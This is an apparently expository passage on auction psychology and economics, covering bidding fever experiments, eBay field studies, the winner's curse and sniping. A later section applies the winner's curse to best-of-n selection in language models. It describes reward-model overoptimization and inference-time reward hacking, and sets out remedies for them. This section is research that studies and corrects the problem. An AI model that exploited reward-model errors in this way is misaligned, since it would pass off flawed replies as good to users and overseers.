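Researchers can use physiological measurements to check whether bidders are aroused without relying on what they say. Adam, Krämer and Müller (2015) took such measurements in two laboratory experiments, described in *Auction Fever!* In one of them, which Marc Adam outlines in his slides *Using Heart Rate Measurements to Understand and Support Decision Making*, 240 people bid in groups of three over 15 rounds. The price began at 25 units, each worth €0.20, and rose by one unit at every tick of a clock. The clock ran fast for some participants and slowly for others, and some bid against people while others bid against computers.

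Participants were more aroused when the clock ran fast and less aroused when their rivals were computers. They also bid more under time pressure, which the researchers attributed to arousal. Time pressure and arousal both had less effect on bids when the rivals were computers. A short countdown therefore seems to raise bids mostly by intensifying competition with other people.

The experimenters controlled the clock and the type of rival, so there is good evidence that both affect bids. They did not control bidders' heart rates, which could rise simply because a bidder who stays in until the price is high has more at stake. Adam's dissertation, *Measuring Emotions in Electronic Auctions* (2010), supports this possibility by showing that the private value an experimenter assigns to a bidder directly affects her arousal.

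In other formats, excitement seems to go with lower bids. Adam, Krämer and Weinhardt (2012), in *Excitement Up! Price Down!*, ran Dutch auctions with four groups of 24 people. The price fell by 2 units a second in two of the groups and by 0.2 units a second in the others. The faster clock made bidders more excited, and more excited bidders tended to wait for a lower price, although this second link was only marginally significant (p < 0.10). Teubner, Adam and Riordan, in *The Impact of Computerized Agents on Immediate Emotions, Overall Arousal*, used first-price sealed auctions with assigned values. Participants were more aroused when bidding against people than against computers. Higher arousal went with lower bids when they faced people, but was unrelated to bids when they faced computers.

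Arousal may make people take more risks, which would fit all these results. In a first-price or Dutch auction, a bidder who knows her value takes a risk by bidding low, because she gives up some chance of winning in return for a bigger profit if she wins. In an ascending auction, she takes a risk by staying in. If so, a seller who speeds up the clock could lose money in a Dutch auction and gain it in an ascending one, and neither buyers nor sellers should assume that excitement always raises bids.

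A more recent Dutch auction experiment adds little on this point. In *Going, going, gone* (Bennett, Mullard and colleagues, 2020), 66 students competed in threes to stock an imaginary warehouse with imaginary money. The price fell to zero over five seconds, in either 100 small steps or 10 large ones. Step size made no significant difference to the winning price, and prices did not change significantly over five blocks of 12 auctions. In *Why the competitive spirit can take over in auctions*, Bennett (2021) wrote that auction design can "vastly increase competitive arousal" and that participants drained their budgets for short-term victories as the auctions went on. But the experiment did not measure arousal or include a group that bid without human rivals, and its comparison across blocks gives no sign of the worsening he describes.

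### Arousal from outside the auction

To find out whether arousal itself changes bids, an experimenter has to raise it in some people and not others. Adam, Ku and Lux did this with tasks unrelated to the auction, so that participants could not learn anything about the item from them.

In the first experiment, students spent ten minutes matching symbols. One group worked against a tight time limit to energetic music and competed for prizes, while the other had an easier task, more time and spa music. Each student then made sealed first-price bids for two jars of coins, one containing €2.37 and the other €11.85. Electrodes failed or gave unclear signals for 26 of the 144 students, leaving 118. Heart measurements confirmed that the first group was more aroused, and it bid about half a standard deviation more. Winning prices were €0.46 higher for the €2.37 jar and €0.96 higher for the €11.85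 jar, but this difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.07).

The first group had just been competing, so its members may have carried a competitive mood into the auction. In the second experiment, the researchers removed the competition and instead asked 150 students to write an essay against their own opinion on tuition fees. They told half the students that they had to write it and stressed to the others that they could refuse. Earlier research had found that people feel more tension, and show more arousal, when they have chosen to argue against their own beliefs. The researchers excluded five students in the free-choice group who refused. The rest of that group bid €1.98 on average for the jar worth €2.37, compared with €1.62 in the other group, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. Both averages were below the jar's value, but winners in the free-choice group paid €2.75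 on average, losing €0.38. Winners in the other group paid €2.38 on average, almost exactly what the jar contained.

The third experiment took place online and used pictures and music. The aroused group saw sharks, fire and injuries, and the calm group saw stationery and pebbles. The aroused group offered £0.90 on average for a jar containing £0.82, and the calm group offered £0.81. Bids varied by about 70 pence within each group, so a gap of 9 pence could easily be chance. The gap became significant (p = 0.032) only after the researchers adjusted for how happy people felt. They had also excluded 26 people for bidding unusually high amounts, although bidding fever is supposed to produce very high bids. More usefully, nobody mentioned the picture task or their emotions when asked what had affected their bid. Bidders may therefore be unable to report the influence, which would limit what a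 tester can learn by asking them.

These experiments are the best evidence that arousal can raise bids. They seem to conflict with Teubner and colleagues' finding that aroused bidders bid less under the same payment rule, but risk-taking may explain this difference too. Teubner's participants knew their values and could gamble only by bidding low, whereas nobody knew what was in the jars, so a high bid was also a gamble. Adam and colleagues say they cannot tell how arousal affects bids. It might change people's attitude to risk or how they process information, or people might mistake their agitation for interest in the item.

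### Human rivals and software

*Bidding Frenzy* (Häubl and Popkowski Leszczyc, 2019) provides some of the clearest evidence on rivalry, with five experiments on the effect of how quickly a competitor answers a bid. According to a University of Alberta press release, *Intensity of bidding drives desire to win and willingness to pay* (Brown, 2018), each participant bid against a program that could answer quickly or slowly, but was told it was a live online auction across the campus. People who got quick answers saw the auction as more competitive, wanted more strongly to win and were willing to pay more.

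The experiments rule out several other explanations. Häubl and Popkowski Leszczyc separated the effect of reply speed from the effects of time pressure and of the auction's length and overall pace. Quick replies did not change what participants thought the product was worth on the market, so they had not taken a rival's eagerness as a sign of quality. The number of rivals made no difference, and one fast opponent was enough to produce the effect. The effect disappeared when participants understood that a software agent was setting the speed.

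The participants who believed they were facing people were also facing a program, so the effect came from what they believed about their opponent. This helps answer the question from the dining set example of whether a higher figure reached during the bidding reflects something the buyer has learned. These bidders learned nothing about the product's market value from a stranger's fast reply, yet they were willing to pay more for it. An analyst would therefore have good reason not to treat the increase as a better estimate of what the product was worth to them, though it could include what they were willing to pay for an enjoyable contest.

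Popkowski Leszczyc compares the software condition to eBay, where automatic bidding responds to most bids immediately. The comparison is imperfect because a person sets the maximum for each automatic bid. Bidders may be less calm if they imagine that person than if they think of the system as a machine.

Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of reward processing during Becker–DeGroot–Marschak and Vickrey auctions*, recorded the brain activity of 28 people who made sealed bids for household products against either a human or a random number generator. The best strategy in both tasks is to bid what the product is worth to the bidder, but they note that earlier studies had repeatedly shown that people behave differently in the two.

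### Attachment and the fear of losing

Heyman, Orhun and Ariely (2004) studied both attachment and rivalry in *Auction fever*, using one auction with hypothetical bids and one with real money. They proposed that bidders develop a partial sense of ownership, called quasi-endowment, which grows with time spent in the auction and especially with time in the lead. According to *Power of touch*, a later study of attachment through handling, Heyman and colleagues varied how many rounds a bidder could take part in and found that this could affect the bidder's valuation. They concluded that attachment and opponents can each lead to overbidding. But bidders who take part in more rounds also have more effort to justify, so escalation would predict the same result. Malmendier and Lee also found no link between time in the lead and overpaying in their board-game auctions, as described in the previous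 section.

Another paper, *Auction Fever: Theory and Experimental Evidence*, also gives attachment as the reason dynamic auctions tend to attract higher bids than one-shot sealed-bid auctions. Its participants had incomplete knowledge of what a hypothetical good was worth to them. This is more realistic than assigning them an exact value, and it allows a feeling of ownership to influence their bids more.

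Adding more bidders can have opposite effects depending on whether attachment or rivalry drives bids. If people become attached to what they expect to get, extra rivals should make Ruth less hopeful, less attached and less willing to bid, whereas a competitive bidder should be at least as keen as before. Attachment should produce this decline for real objects but not for tokens with an assigned cash value. *Loss Aversion and Competition in Vickrey Auctions* reports an experiment on this prediction and attributes its results to attachment. If that is right, experiments with assigned values may miss one way competition affects bids for ordinary goods.

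People can fear losing an auction without being attached to the item, because defeat can be unpleasant in itself. In *Understanding Overbidding* (2008), Delgado, Schotter and colleagues scanned people's brains during auctions and lotteries, looking at the striatum, a region involved in responses to reward. According to National Geographic's *Why do people overbid in auctions?*, winning produced similar responses in both games. Losing reduced activity in the striatum only in the auction, and the drop was largest in those who overbid most. The losers had not lost any money, which led Delgado to conclude that the fear of losing drives overbidding more than the joy of winning does.

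A correlation in a brain scan cannot show causation, so the researchers also ran an experiment that varied how they described the auction. It had three groups (Wilbert 2008). The first received values and bid. The second would get 15 extra experimental dollars for winning. The third received 15 experimental dollars at the start and would have to return them after losing. The last two groups faced the same incentives. If the item is worth v and the winner pays m, the winner in either group ends up with v − m + 15 and a loser with nothing. A rational bidder would therefore bid the same amount in both, but the third group tended to bid the most.

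This is good evidence that people bid more when a defeat looks like a loss, but it does not show that the fear of losing outweighs the joy of winning in every auction. In the skin measurements that Adam summarises, bidders reacted more strongly to winning than to losing in ascending auctions, and more strongly to losing in Dutch auctions. The difference may arise because a Dutch auction ends without warning when somebody else bids.

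### The field experiment on eBay

Laboratory participants often bid with money the experimenter has just given them. *Learning and the possibility of losing own money reduce overbidding* points out that people may take more risks with such money, and that some overbid because they misunderstand the payment rule. Evidence from real markets avoids the first problem, but sellers do not set up their auctions at random.

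Many field studies have looked at starting prices. By the time an auction that opens at $1 reaches $7, it has attracted more bids than one that opens at $7, and its bidders have spent longer in it. If excitement, attachment, escalation or following the crowd raises bids, the first auction should attract more bidding from that point on. Podwol and Schneider list two earlier studies in which a higher starting price was associated with a higher final price or more bidding, three in which it was associated with a lower final price or less bidding, and one that found no effect. They suspected that differences in the goods and in demand explained these results, since sellers tend to set higher starting prices for better items.

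To remove such differences, they sold 420 new DVDs on eBay in the summer of 2007, listed in pairs with identical wording and the same start and end times. One DVD in each pair opened at $0.99 and the other at just under $7 on average. By the time bidding on the $0.99 DVD reached the other's starting price, it had attracted an average of 4.8 bidders and 7.6 bids, so the conditions for bidding fever should have been in place.

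The low starting price had no such effect. When the analysis compared twins and left out auctions with a single bidder, auctions that had opened low were no more likely to receive another bid at any given price. In the 57 pairs where both DVDs sold for more than the higher starting price, the one that had opened low sold for 49 cents less on average. The differences within these pairs had a standard deviation of $1.86, which gives a margin of error of about 49 cents either way. Even at the upper end of that range, opening low would have raised the final price by almost nothing.

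Single-bidder auctions matter because of the way eBay sets prices. An auction that opened at $7 and stands at $7 may have only one bidder, but one that opened at $0.99 and stands at $7 must have at least two. The second is more likely to receive another bid simply because somebody else is already bidding. Podwol and Schneider also collected data on 1,920 ordinary eBay auctions and reproduced the strong effect that Uri Simonsohn and Dan Ariely had found in a similar sample. The effect disappeared when they compared similar auctions and excluded those with a single bidder.

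This undermines the earlier field evidence more than the laboratory experiments. Podwol and Schneider say their test does not apply to the model of Ku and colleagues, in which arousal is stronger in front of a live audience and does not increase with the number of bidders beyond two. Häubl and Popkowski Leszczyc likewise found that one fast human rival is enough to raise bids, and eBay's automatic bidding may weaken that effect. The DVD auctions do show that a long list of earlier bids is not enough to make eBay users overbid on a cheap and familiar product.

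Gift cards are useful for finding overbidding in the field because their value is printed on them. Adam, Ku and Lux cite a study by Matthew Jones in which 41.1 percent of eBay auctions for Amazon gift certificates ended above face value. In *The Rational Irrationality of Auction Fever*, McCarter and Winn (2019) studied bidding on gift cards, other consumer products on eBay and items in a laboratory. They found bidding fever less likely when more money was at stake, as they had predicted from the theory that people allow themselves to be irrational when it costs them little. The welfare loss on a typical purchase may therefore be small, and the percentage by which people overpay for a small gift card may not apply to a car.

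High bids can also come from habits that involve no excitement. In *Round Bidding in Auctions*, van Oldeniel, Snyder and Soetevent (2025) studied hundreds of thousands of online auctions in the Netherlands and found that people tend to bid round numbers. Round winning bids were higher than the average for the same item, and bidders made fewer round bids as they gained experience. Choosing a round number may be a shortcut that people use even when calm, so an unusually high bid is not in itself evidence of excitement.

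### Excitement, impulse and compulsion

Excitement, impulse and compulsion are different, though critics of auctions and apps often move from saying that people are excited to saying that they cannot stop. Excitement is a state of body and mind, and a person can be excited while doing what she wants, as people on roller coasters are. An impulse is an urge to act without the thought she would normally give the decision, and a pause might change her mind. Compulsion is a lasting difficulty in stopping. Clinicians diagnosing gambling disorder look for a pattern such as repeated failures to cut down, attempts to win back losses, and damage to work or relationships.

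Heart rate and skin measurements show how excited a bidder is, but not whether she welcomes the excitement. Delgado's scans measured healthy volunteers' responses to winning and losing. They are not a test for addiction, although addiction researchers also study the striatum. Bidding past a limit, as some people did at the cow auctions, is a closer measure of impulse, although a bidder may have a good reason to raise her limit. A stricter test would give some bidders a pause before their final bid and ask all bidders about the purchase a week later. If the pause lowered bids and those who had no pause regretted theirs, it would be reasonable to attribute the higher bids to impulse.

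None of these experiments shows a loss of control in the clinical sense. Most observed volunteers for a single session, with small sums at stake, and they did not test whether anyone had tried to stop bidding and failed. The closest case is the executive, quoted by Ku, who paid $2,000 for a $20 bill. He said that he had gone far beyond his own limits and that "my ego took over". His account describes losing control on one day, but a clinician would need to know whether it kept happening and how it affected the rest of his life.

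## Correcting for selection: the winner's curse and the weight of a few overbidders

A calm bidder who cares only about profit can still overpay, because the bidder who wins is often the one who guessed too high. Suppose the drilling rights to a tract are worth $100 million to every oil company, but no company knows this. Each company's geologists produce an estimate that is equally likely to fall anywhere from $80 million to $120 million. These estimates are right on average, so a company that relied on them would make no systematic error across all the tracts it studied, but it would still overestimate the value of the tracts it won.

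On average, the estimates of n companies split the $40 million range into n + 1 equal gaps. The highest estimate is one gap below the top, at 120 − 40/(n + 1), so it exceeds the true value by 20(n − 1)/(n + 1). With five companies, that is $13.3 million. If they all bid their own estimates in a first-price auction, the winner loses that much on average, which is known as the winner's curse.

### How far to shade a bid

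A company can protect itself by shading its bid, which means bidding less than its estimate. With five bidders, subtracting $13.3 million would only let the winner break even, so a company that wants a profit must subtract more. Suppose its rivals all subtract k million, and it considers subtracting slightly less, which raises its bid by a small amount d.

- It pays d more in the one auction in five that it would have won anyway, which costs d/5 on average.
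- It also wins some auctions in which it would have fallen just short of the best rival. Its chance of winning rises by d/40, because its estimate could fall anywhere in a range of 40. When two companies tie for the highest of five estimates, both are 12 too high on average, so each extra win brings a profit of k − 12.

The company has no reason to change its bid when d(k − 12)/40 equals d/5, which happens at k = 20. If every company bids $20 million below its estimate, the winner pays $93.3 million on average and makes $6.7 million. The same calculation gives a $20 million discount for any number of bidders, but with more bidders, a larger share of the discount goes towards correcting the winner's overestimate.

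| Companies bidding | Average error in the highest estimate ($ million) | Winner's average profit after subtracting 20 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 16.4 | 3.6 |
| 50 | 19.2 | 0.8 |

Here, extra rivals give a bidder reason to bid more but also reason to be more cautious, and the two effects cancel exactly. In experiments where participants know the range of possible values, though, the best bid falls slightly as more rivals join.

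In a second-price auction with five bidders, a company should bid 12 below its estimate. Its bid changes the outcome only when it is close to the best rival's, and in those cases its estimate is 12 too high on average. Bidders therefore need to apply Vickrey's advice to bid one's value carefully when the value is common, because the value a company should expect if it wins is lower than its geologists' estimate.

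A winner can make this mistake without losing money. Thaler counts earning less than expected as a milder form of the curse. If all five companies bid $15 million below their estimates, the winner would expect to make $15 million but would make $1.7 million on average, so an analyst who looked only for losses would miss the error.

### Oil leases, coin jars and a company for sale

Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, first described the winner's curse in 1971. They had found that, excluding the years before 1950, oil companies earned less on their Gulf of Mexico leases than a local credit union would have paid them. They also reported that the winning bids in a 1969 sale of Alaskan leases totalled $900 million, while the second-highest bids totalled only $370 million. This gap suggests that the companies' estimates differed widely, which makes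 a severe curse possible but does not prove that the winners overpaid.

Later studies differ on whether the Gulf leases made money. Thaler reports that Mead, Moseidjord and Sorensen examined 1,223 leases issued between 1954 and 1969 and found an average loss of $192,128 per lease, using a discount rate of 12.5 percent. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau found a profit, using a rate of 5 percent after inflation and other different assumptions.

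Hendricks and colleagues also calculated what each of 18 companies or consortia would have earned by scaling all its bids up or down while its rivals' bids stayed the same. Twelve would have earned more by bidding less. The median bidder's best bids were 68 percent of its actual ones, and Texaco's were 15 percent. This calculation is a more useful test than profit, because a company can make money on a lease and still have bid too much for it. But it relies on hindsight, so a figure as extreme as Texaco's may partly reflect bad luck.

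Experimenters avoid this difficulty by selling things whose value they know. Max Bazerman and William Samuelson held 48 sealed-bid auctions among MBA students for jars of coins and other objects, each worth $8. The students' average estimate was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, a loss of $2.01.

In another of their experiments, people overpaid without any rival bidders. Participants made an offer for a company worth between $0 and $100 a share to its owners, with every value equally likely, and 50 percent more to the buyer. The owners knew the value and would accept any offer at or above it. An offer of $60 a share, if accepted, loses $15 on average, even though the company is worth $75 a share to the buyer on average. This is because the owners accept $60 only if the shares are worth $60 or less to them, so the shares they sell are worth an average of $30 to them and $45 to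 the buyer. Every positive offer loses money on average, yet more than 90 percent of participants made one. When 69 MBA students played 20 rounds for money and saw the result each time, only five learned to offer $1 or less.

John Kagel and Dan Levin found that experience in small auctions did not prepare people for larger ones. Their participants typically started in groups of three to five, where they made 65 percent of the profit that theory predicted. In groups of six or seven, they responded to the extra rivals by bidding more and lost $0.88 per auction, although theory predicted a profit of $4.68. In a related experiment, construction managers, who bid for contracts as part of their job, did no better than students. The researchers suggested that the managers relied on rules of thumb from their trade, which did not help them in an unfamiliar auction.

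### Confusion and rivalry as causes of the curse

Rivalry may contribute to these mistakes, along with what looks like faulty reasoning. In *The value of victory* (2008), van den Bos and colleagues found that participants bidding for common-value items bid close to the rational level against computers but above it against people. The pattern held even when participants did not have to work out the correct strategy themselves. The researchers concluded that people value beating other people.

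A follow-up, *Pyrrhic victories* (2013), found higher bids in a setting that evoked the rivalry between Stanford and Berkeley than in a control group. This evidence is weaker, since the experiment had about 40 participants and the difference was significant only in a one-sided test. Both groups learned at similar rates to bid closer to the best level.

Computer opponents may also make the problem easier to understand. In *The Winner's Curse: Conditional Reasoning & Belief Formation*, Koch and Penczynski (2015) had pairs of people bid for an item. One person received an estimate 3 units too high and the other received one 3 units too low, but neither knew which they had. In a second version of the game, the rules accounted for what winning implied about the estimate, so participants didn't have to work it out. They avoided the curse more often in this version, although they were still bidding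 against people.

Participants also bid less against a computer that followed a simple, known strategy. They kept bidding less when they later faced people, so at least part of this effect seems to come from better understanding. When Koch and Penczynski combined the easier rules with computer opponents, bids matched the theory well. Rivalry could still add to the winner's curse, but confusion alone can produce much of it.

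People also differ greatly in how well they correct for the winner's curse. When an item's value is at least partly the same for all bidders, winning suggests that the others had lower estimates of it. In *Bidding in first-price and second-price interdependent-values auctions*, Turocy and Cason (2015) estimated how far students allowed for this, on a scale from 0 (fully) to 1 (not at all). More than half of the students were at one end or the other, so an average near the middle would describe few of them.

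### How a few overbidders set many prices

When bidders differ this much, prices can be a poor guide to how most of them behave. This also holds for private-value goods, whatever the reason people overbid. In the board-game auctions that Lee and Malmendier studied, 42 percent of auctions ended above the fixed price, but only 17 percent of bidders ever bid above it.

Suppose eight people enter each auction and each has a 17 percent chance of being an overbidder. The chance that an auction has no overbidders is 0.83⁸, or 22.5 percent, and the chance that it has exactly one is 8 × 0.17 × 0.83⁷, or 36.9 percent. The remaining auctions, about 41 percent, have at least two overbidders, the minimum needed to push the price in a second-price auction above the fixed price.

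The calculation assumes that overbidders arrive independently and are equally likely to enter any auction. If they crowded into a few auctions, fewer auctions would end above the fixed price. Malmendier and Szeidl (2020), in *Fishing for fools*, used the actual number of bidders in each of 138 auctions to predict that 41 percent would end above the fixed price, and 43 percent did. They explain that this match mainly shows that overbidders were spread fairly evenly across the auctions.

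The match may also be partly luck. eBay's records list the winner's bid as the price paid, so they don't show when a winner who paid less than the fixed price was willing to pay more than it. The true share of overbidders is therefore probably higher than 17 percent.

Overbidders affect prices out of proportion to their numbers only if there are enough of them. If 5 percent of bidders overbid, about 6 percent of auctions with eight bidders include at least two overbidders. If 17 percent overbid, that share rises to 41 percent with eight bidders and 88 percent with twenty.

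Malmendier and Szeidl use "fishing for fools" to describe how markets select buyers who overestimate what they are buying. In their basic model, an item is worth v to everybody, but each buyer has a probability π of wrongly believing, during the sale, that it is worth a higher amount, v_B. A second-price auction brings in v + q(v_B − v) on average, where q is the chance that at least two buyers are biased. They compare this with a negotiation between the seller and one randomly chosen buyer, where bias can add at most π(v_B − v) to the average price.

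Suppose a game is worth $130, biased buyers think it is worth $150, and 17 percent of eight potential buyers are biased. Negotiating with a random buyer would raise the seller's revenue by at most $3.40, whereas an auction would raise it by about $8.10. A shop that charged $150 would find a willing buyer only 77 percent of the time and take in $116 on average, so it does better to charge $130 and gains nothing from the bias. Charging $150 would pay off only if more than about 22 percent of buyers were biased. Because an auction lets a seller profit from a small number of mistaken buyers, the seller may choose an auction even when a shop would be cheaper to run.

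In Malmendier and Szeidl's fuller model, buyers value the item differently, so it can go to a biased bidder who would enjoy it less than someone else. A collector who values a game at $145 may lose to somebody who would get $90 of enjoyment from it but briefly thinks it is worth $150. If every biased bidder outbids every unbiased one, a biased bidder wins any auction that has at least one. On that assumption, Malmendier and Szeidl calculate that biased bidders won about 73 percent of the board-game auctions, though they could not observe this directly. The loss to other bidders was smaller than in the model because they could still buy the game from a retailer.

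Most bidders in these auctions never bid above the fixed price, so finding that 42 percent of prices are too high does not mean that 42 percent of bidders need protection. A remedy aimed at the few who overbid could correct many prices while leaving the others free to bid as before.

### Choosing the highest-scoring output

The arithmetic of the winner's curse applies whenever somebody chooses the option with the highest estimated value. Smith and Winkler's *The optimizer's curse* (2006) shows that the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose three projects are all worth zero, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a manager who relies on it will on average get 0.85 less than expected.

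The problem remains when one project really is the best, so making the right choice doesn't guarantee that the estimate behind it was accurate. In a correction to their own figures, Smith and Winkler (2007) calculated that when the true values are one standard deviation apart, the manager picks the best project 73 percent of the time but still overestimates the chosen project by 0.54 on average. They had originally reported an overestimate of only 0.22.

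Engineers make the same kind of choice when they use best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n replies to a request, a reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. Let each reply's score U be the sum of its true value V and an error X. Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

- The scores have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, and so a standard deviation of about 1.41.
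- The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50.
- Value and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average half of any high score is error. The winning reply's true value averages 1.25.

The reward model overstates the winning reply's value by 1.25, although its errors average zero across all replies. With perfect scores, the selected reply would have had an average value of 1.77. This error is statistical and would occur even if every rater were calm and sincere and no user had ever felt an urge to keep using the product. Finding it in an AI system is therefore not evidence that the system has made anyone dependent on it.

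Selection is still useful in this example, because a randomly chosen reply has an average value of 0. Generating more replies helps further. With 1,000 of them, the winning reply's score averages 4.58 and its true value averages 2.29. An engineer who took the scores literally would overestimate the winning reply's value but would be right to keep selecting.

### When more selection makes replies worse

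This result depends on the error having thin tails, so that very large errors are extremely rare. Suppose that one reply in 1,000 also triggers a fault in the reward model, which adds a random bonus of up to 1,000 points. If any replies trigger the fault, one of them almost always scores highest. Its true value averages about 0, because the size of the bonus determines which reply comes first.

| Replies generated | Chance of at least one faulty reply | Average true value of the winner |
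|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2% | 1.23 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.84 |
| 5,000 | 99% | 0.02 |

Selecting more strongly for high scores improves the chosen replies at first, but further selection erases that gain while the winning score keeps rising. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this for heavy-tailed errors, which produce extreme values much more often than a normal distribution does. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of replies that pass the score threshold approaches that of unselected replies as the threshold rises. If the error is independent but has thin enough tails, and true value has no upper limit, the average keeps rising with the threshold.

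They also show that the penalty for moving too far from the original model can fail as a safeguard. Developers usually measure the distance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares how likely the two versions are to give each reply. A reply that the reward model overrates by a million points raises the average score by 100 if it appears just once in 10,000 replies. When the errors are heavy-tailed, a model can get a very high score from such rare replies with almost no penalty and be no more useful than before.

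Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the two open reward models they tested, which had 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked roughly normal in most of their tests, and a deliberate search for overrated text found only small gains. But they think errors in practice are probably not independent of quality, in which case thin tails would not guarantee a good result. *Whether or Where?* (2026) cites a test in which fluent but corrupted reasoning steps could keep high scores. A reward model with that weakness would rate polished mistakes too highly, and generating more replies would produce more such mistakes to select from.

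### Evidence of overoptimization and its remedies

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this problem systematically under the name overoptimization, using a large reward model in place of human judges. As they selected or trained harder on a smaller model's scores, the large model's scores rose and then fell. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) finds the same pattern on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with checkable answers, where the accuracy of best-of-n rises and then falls as the number of candidate answers grows.

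*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) traces this decline to the winner's curse. It proves that under best-of-n and several related methods, average true quality has at most one turning point as selection becomes stronger. The theorem also allows quality to keep rising, as it does in the example with normal errors, although the paper describes the rise and fall as inevitable. An engineer who finds a peak can therefore stop there without missing a higher one further on.

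Their algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for this peak using replies that have both a reward-model score and a true score. It can set the number of replies or change how strictly the system selects among them. In the softer version of best-of-n, the probability of selecting a reply with reward-model score r is proportional to e^(λr), so a small λ gives lower-scoring replies a better chance. In their experiments, hedging reduced the damage from overoptimization and took little computation.

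Engineers can also correct the scores, much as a bidder shades a bid. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which pull each estimate towards what they could reasonably have expected beforehand. In the best-of-16 example, this means halving every score. The same reply wins, but the engineer now expects its value to be 1.25 instead of 2.50. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, developed a version for large production systems and report that it reduced bias more than existing methods in evaluations at Meta.

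This correction can change the choice when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose one reply scores 3 and is of an unfamiliar type, for which half the variation in scores is error. Another scores 2 and is of a familiar type, for which only a tenth is error. The corrected scores are 1.5 and 1.8, so the second reply is the better choice. *From Curiosity to Caution* proposes a remedy based on a similar principle, known as pessimism, which gives less credit to options whose value is uncertain. Other researchers combine several reward models, or select more or less cautiously depending on how heavy the tail of the scores appears to be.

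Caution does harm when it rejects replies that really are better, and how useful it is depends on how success is measured. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) judge a method by its win rate, the share of comparisons in which its reply is preferred. They prove that, under mild conditions, properly tuned best-of-n is optimal on this measure and some methods designed to improve on it are not. But a win rate does not measure how much better or worse a reply is. A system whose replies are slightly better in 95 of 100 comparisons and disastrous in the other 5 has a win rate of 95 percent, yet may still leave its users worse off on average.

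All these remedies require a better measure of quality to check the scores against. An engineer can ask new raters, whose errors did not influence the selection, to judge only the winning replies. In the best-of-16 example, the new ratings would average 1.25, showing that the original score was inflated. This works only if the new raters do not share the old ones' biases. If both groups prefer confident answers to correct ones, the new ratings will seem to confirm the old ones, and users will still get the wrong answers.

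## Sniping, ending rules and behaviour that the rules produce

A bid can reflect the rules of the auction as much as the wishes of the bidder. A clear example is sniping, or bidding in the last seconds of an auction. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2015), in *Is Sniping A Problem For Online Auction Markets?*, found that over 30 percent of the eBay auctions they studied had bids in the last ten seconds. In more than a third of mobile phone auctions, the winning bid came in the last second. Buyers snipe even though it looks pointless on a site with automatic bidding, where a buyer can enter her maximum on the first day and let the system bid for her.

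### Why anyone snipes

The used camera in the earlier example is worth $100 to Ruth and $80 to Samir, and bidding opens at $30. If both enter their full values, Ruth pays $81 no matter when she bids, so she gains nothing by waiting.

But Samir may treat eBay like a saleroom and bid only enough to take the lead. If Ruth enters $100 on the first day, he sees he is behind, raises his bid until he reaches $80, and gives up. Ruth still pays $81. If she waits, Samir enters $40, sees that he is leading at $30, and stops there. Three seconds before the close, Ruth enters $100 and wins for $41, one step above his bid. By waiting, she saves $40 and the seller receives $40 less. Samir is no worse off, but he doesn't know that Ruth would have outbid him anyway.

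Backus and colleagues describe a real auction that went much the same way. It opened at $4.99, and the first bidder entered $7. A second bidder tried $6, and a third took the lead with $10. The first bidder then raised their bid to $8.50, which was not enough. With three seconds left, a fourth person entered $19.52 and won at $10.50. The third bidder might have gone higher but had no time. The seller had originally offered the item for immediate purchase at $9.99, 51 cents less than the sniper paid.

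Step-by-step bidding is common enough to make sniping worthwhile. In the same data, people placed more than one bid 29 percent of the time, and 4.4 percent of bidders placed five or more in a single auction. The page design may encourage this. A reader commenting on *Is eBay Extended Bidding Bad for Buyers?* (Steiner, 2026) complained that eBay puts three buttons for small raises in front of the user and plays down the option of entering a much higher maximum.

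### The same bidders under another clock

Amazon once ran auctions with automatic bidding much like eBay's, but with a soft close. A late bid kept the auction open until ten minutes had passed without another bid. In 2002 the economists Alvin Roth and Axel Ockenfels compared the two sites and found that a much larger share of bids came in the closing seconds on eBay. Experienced bidders bid later than beginners on eBay and earlier than beginners on Amazon, which suggests that people learned what each site's rule rewarded.

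The sites may also have attracted different buyers. To rule this out, Dan Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth (2005) ran laboratory auctions in which two bidders were assigned values and the ending was either fixed or extendable. The ending rule alone was enough to produce the difference in late bidding. They warned against assuming that their other conclusions would carry over to real markets, but this result matches the field evidence.

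The timing of a bid is therefore weak evidence about the bidder's state of mind. An analyst might mistake a bid placed three seconds before the close for an impulse, when the buyer had chosen her maximum days earlier and set software to place the bid. On eBay, sniping's share of bids is highest in the middle of the night, when many bidders are asleep and their programs are still running.

### Other explanations for sniping

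Roth and Ockenfels also suggested that snipers might be colluding without any agreement. Suppose Ruth and a rival both value the camera at $100. If they bid early, they push the price to $100 and neither gains anything. If both wait until the last second, and slow connections lose one late bid in five, there is a 16 percent chance that only Ruth's bid arrives. In that case she pays $30 and gains $70, so waiting is worth $11.20 to her on average.

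This explanation works only if late bids often fail. Ely and Hossain (2006), in *Sniping and Squatting in Auction Markets*, used a commercial service to snipe in 272 eBay auctions, and only two of the bids failed. At that rate, waiting would be worth about 50 cents to Ruth. Ariely and his co-authors also rejected the collusion account in favour of one based on step-by-step bidding.

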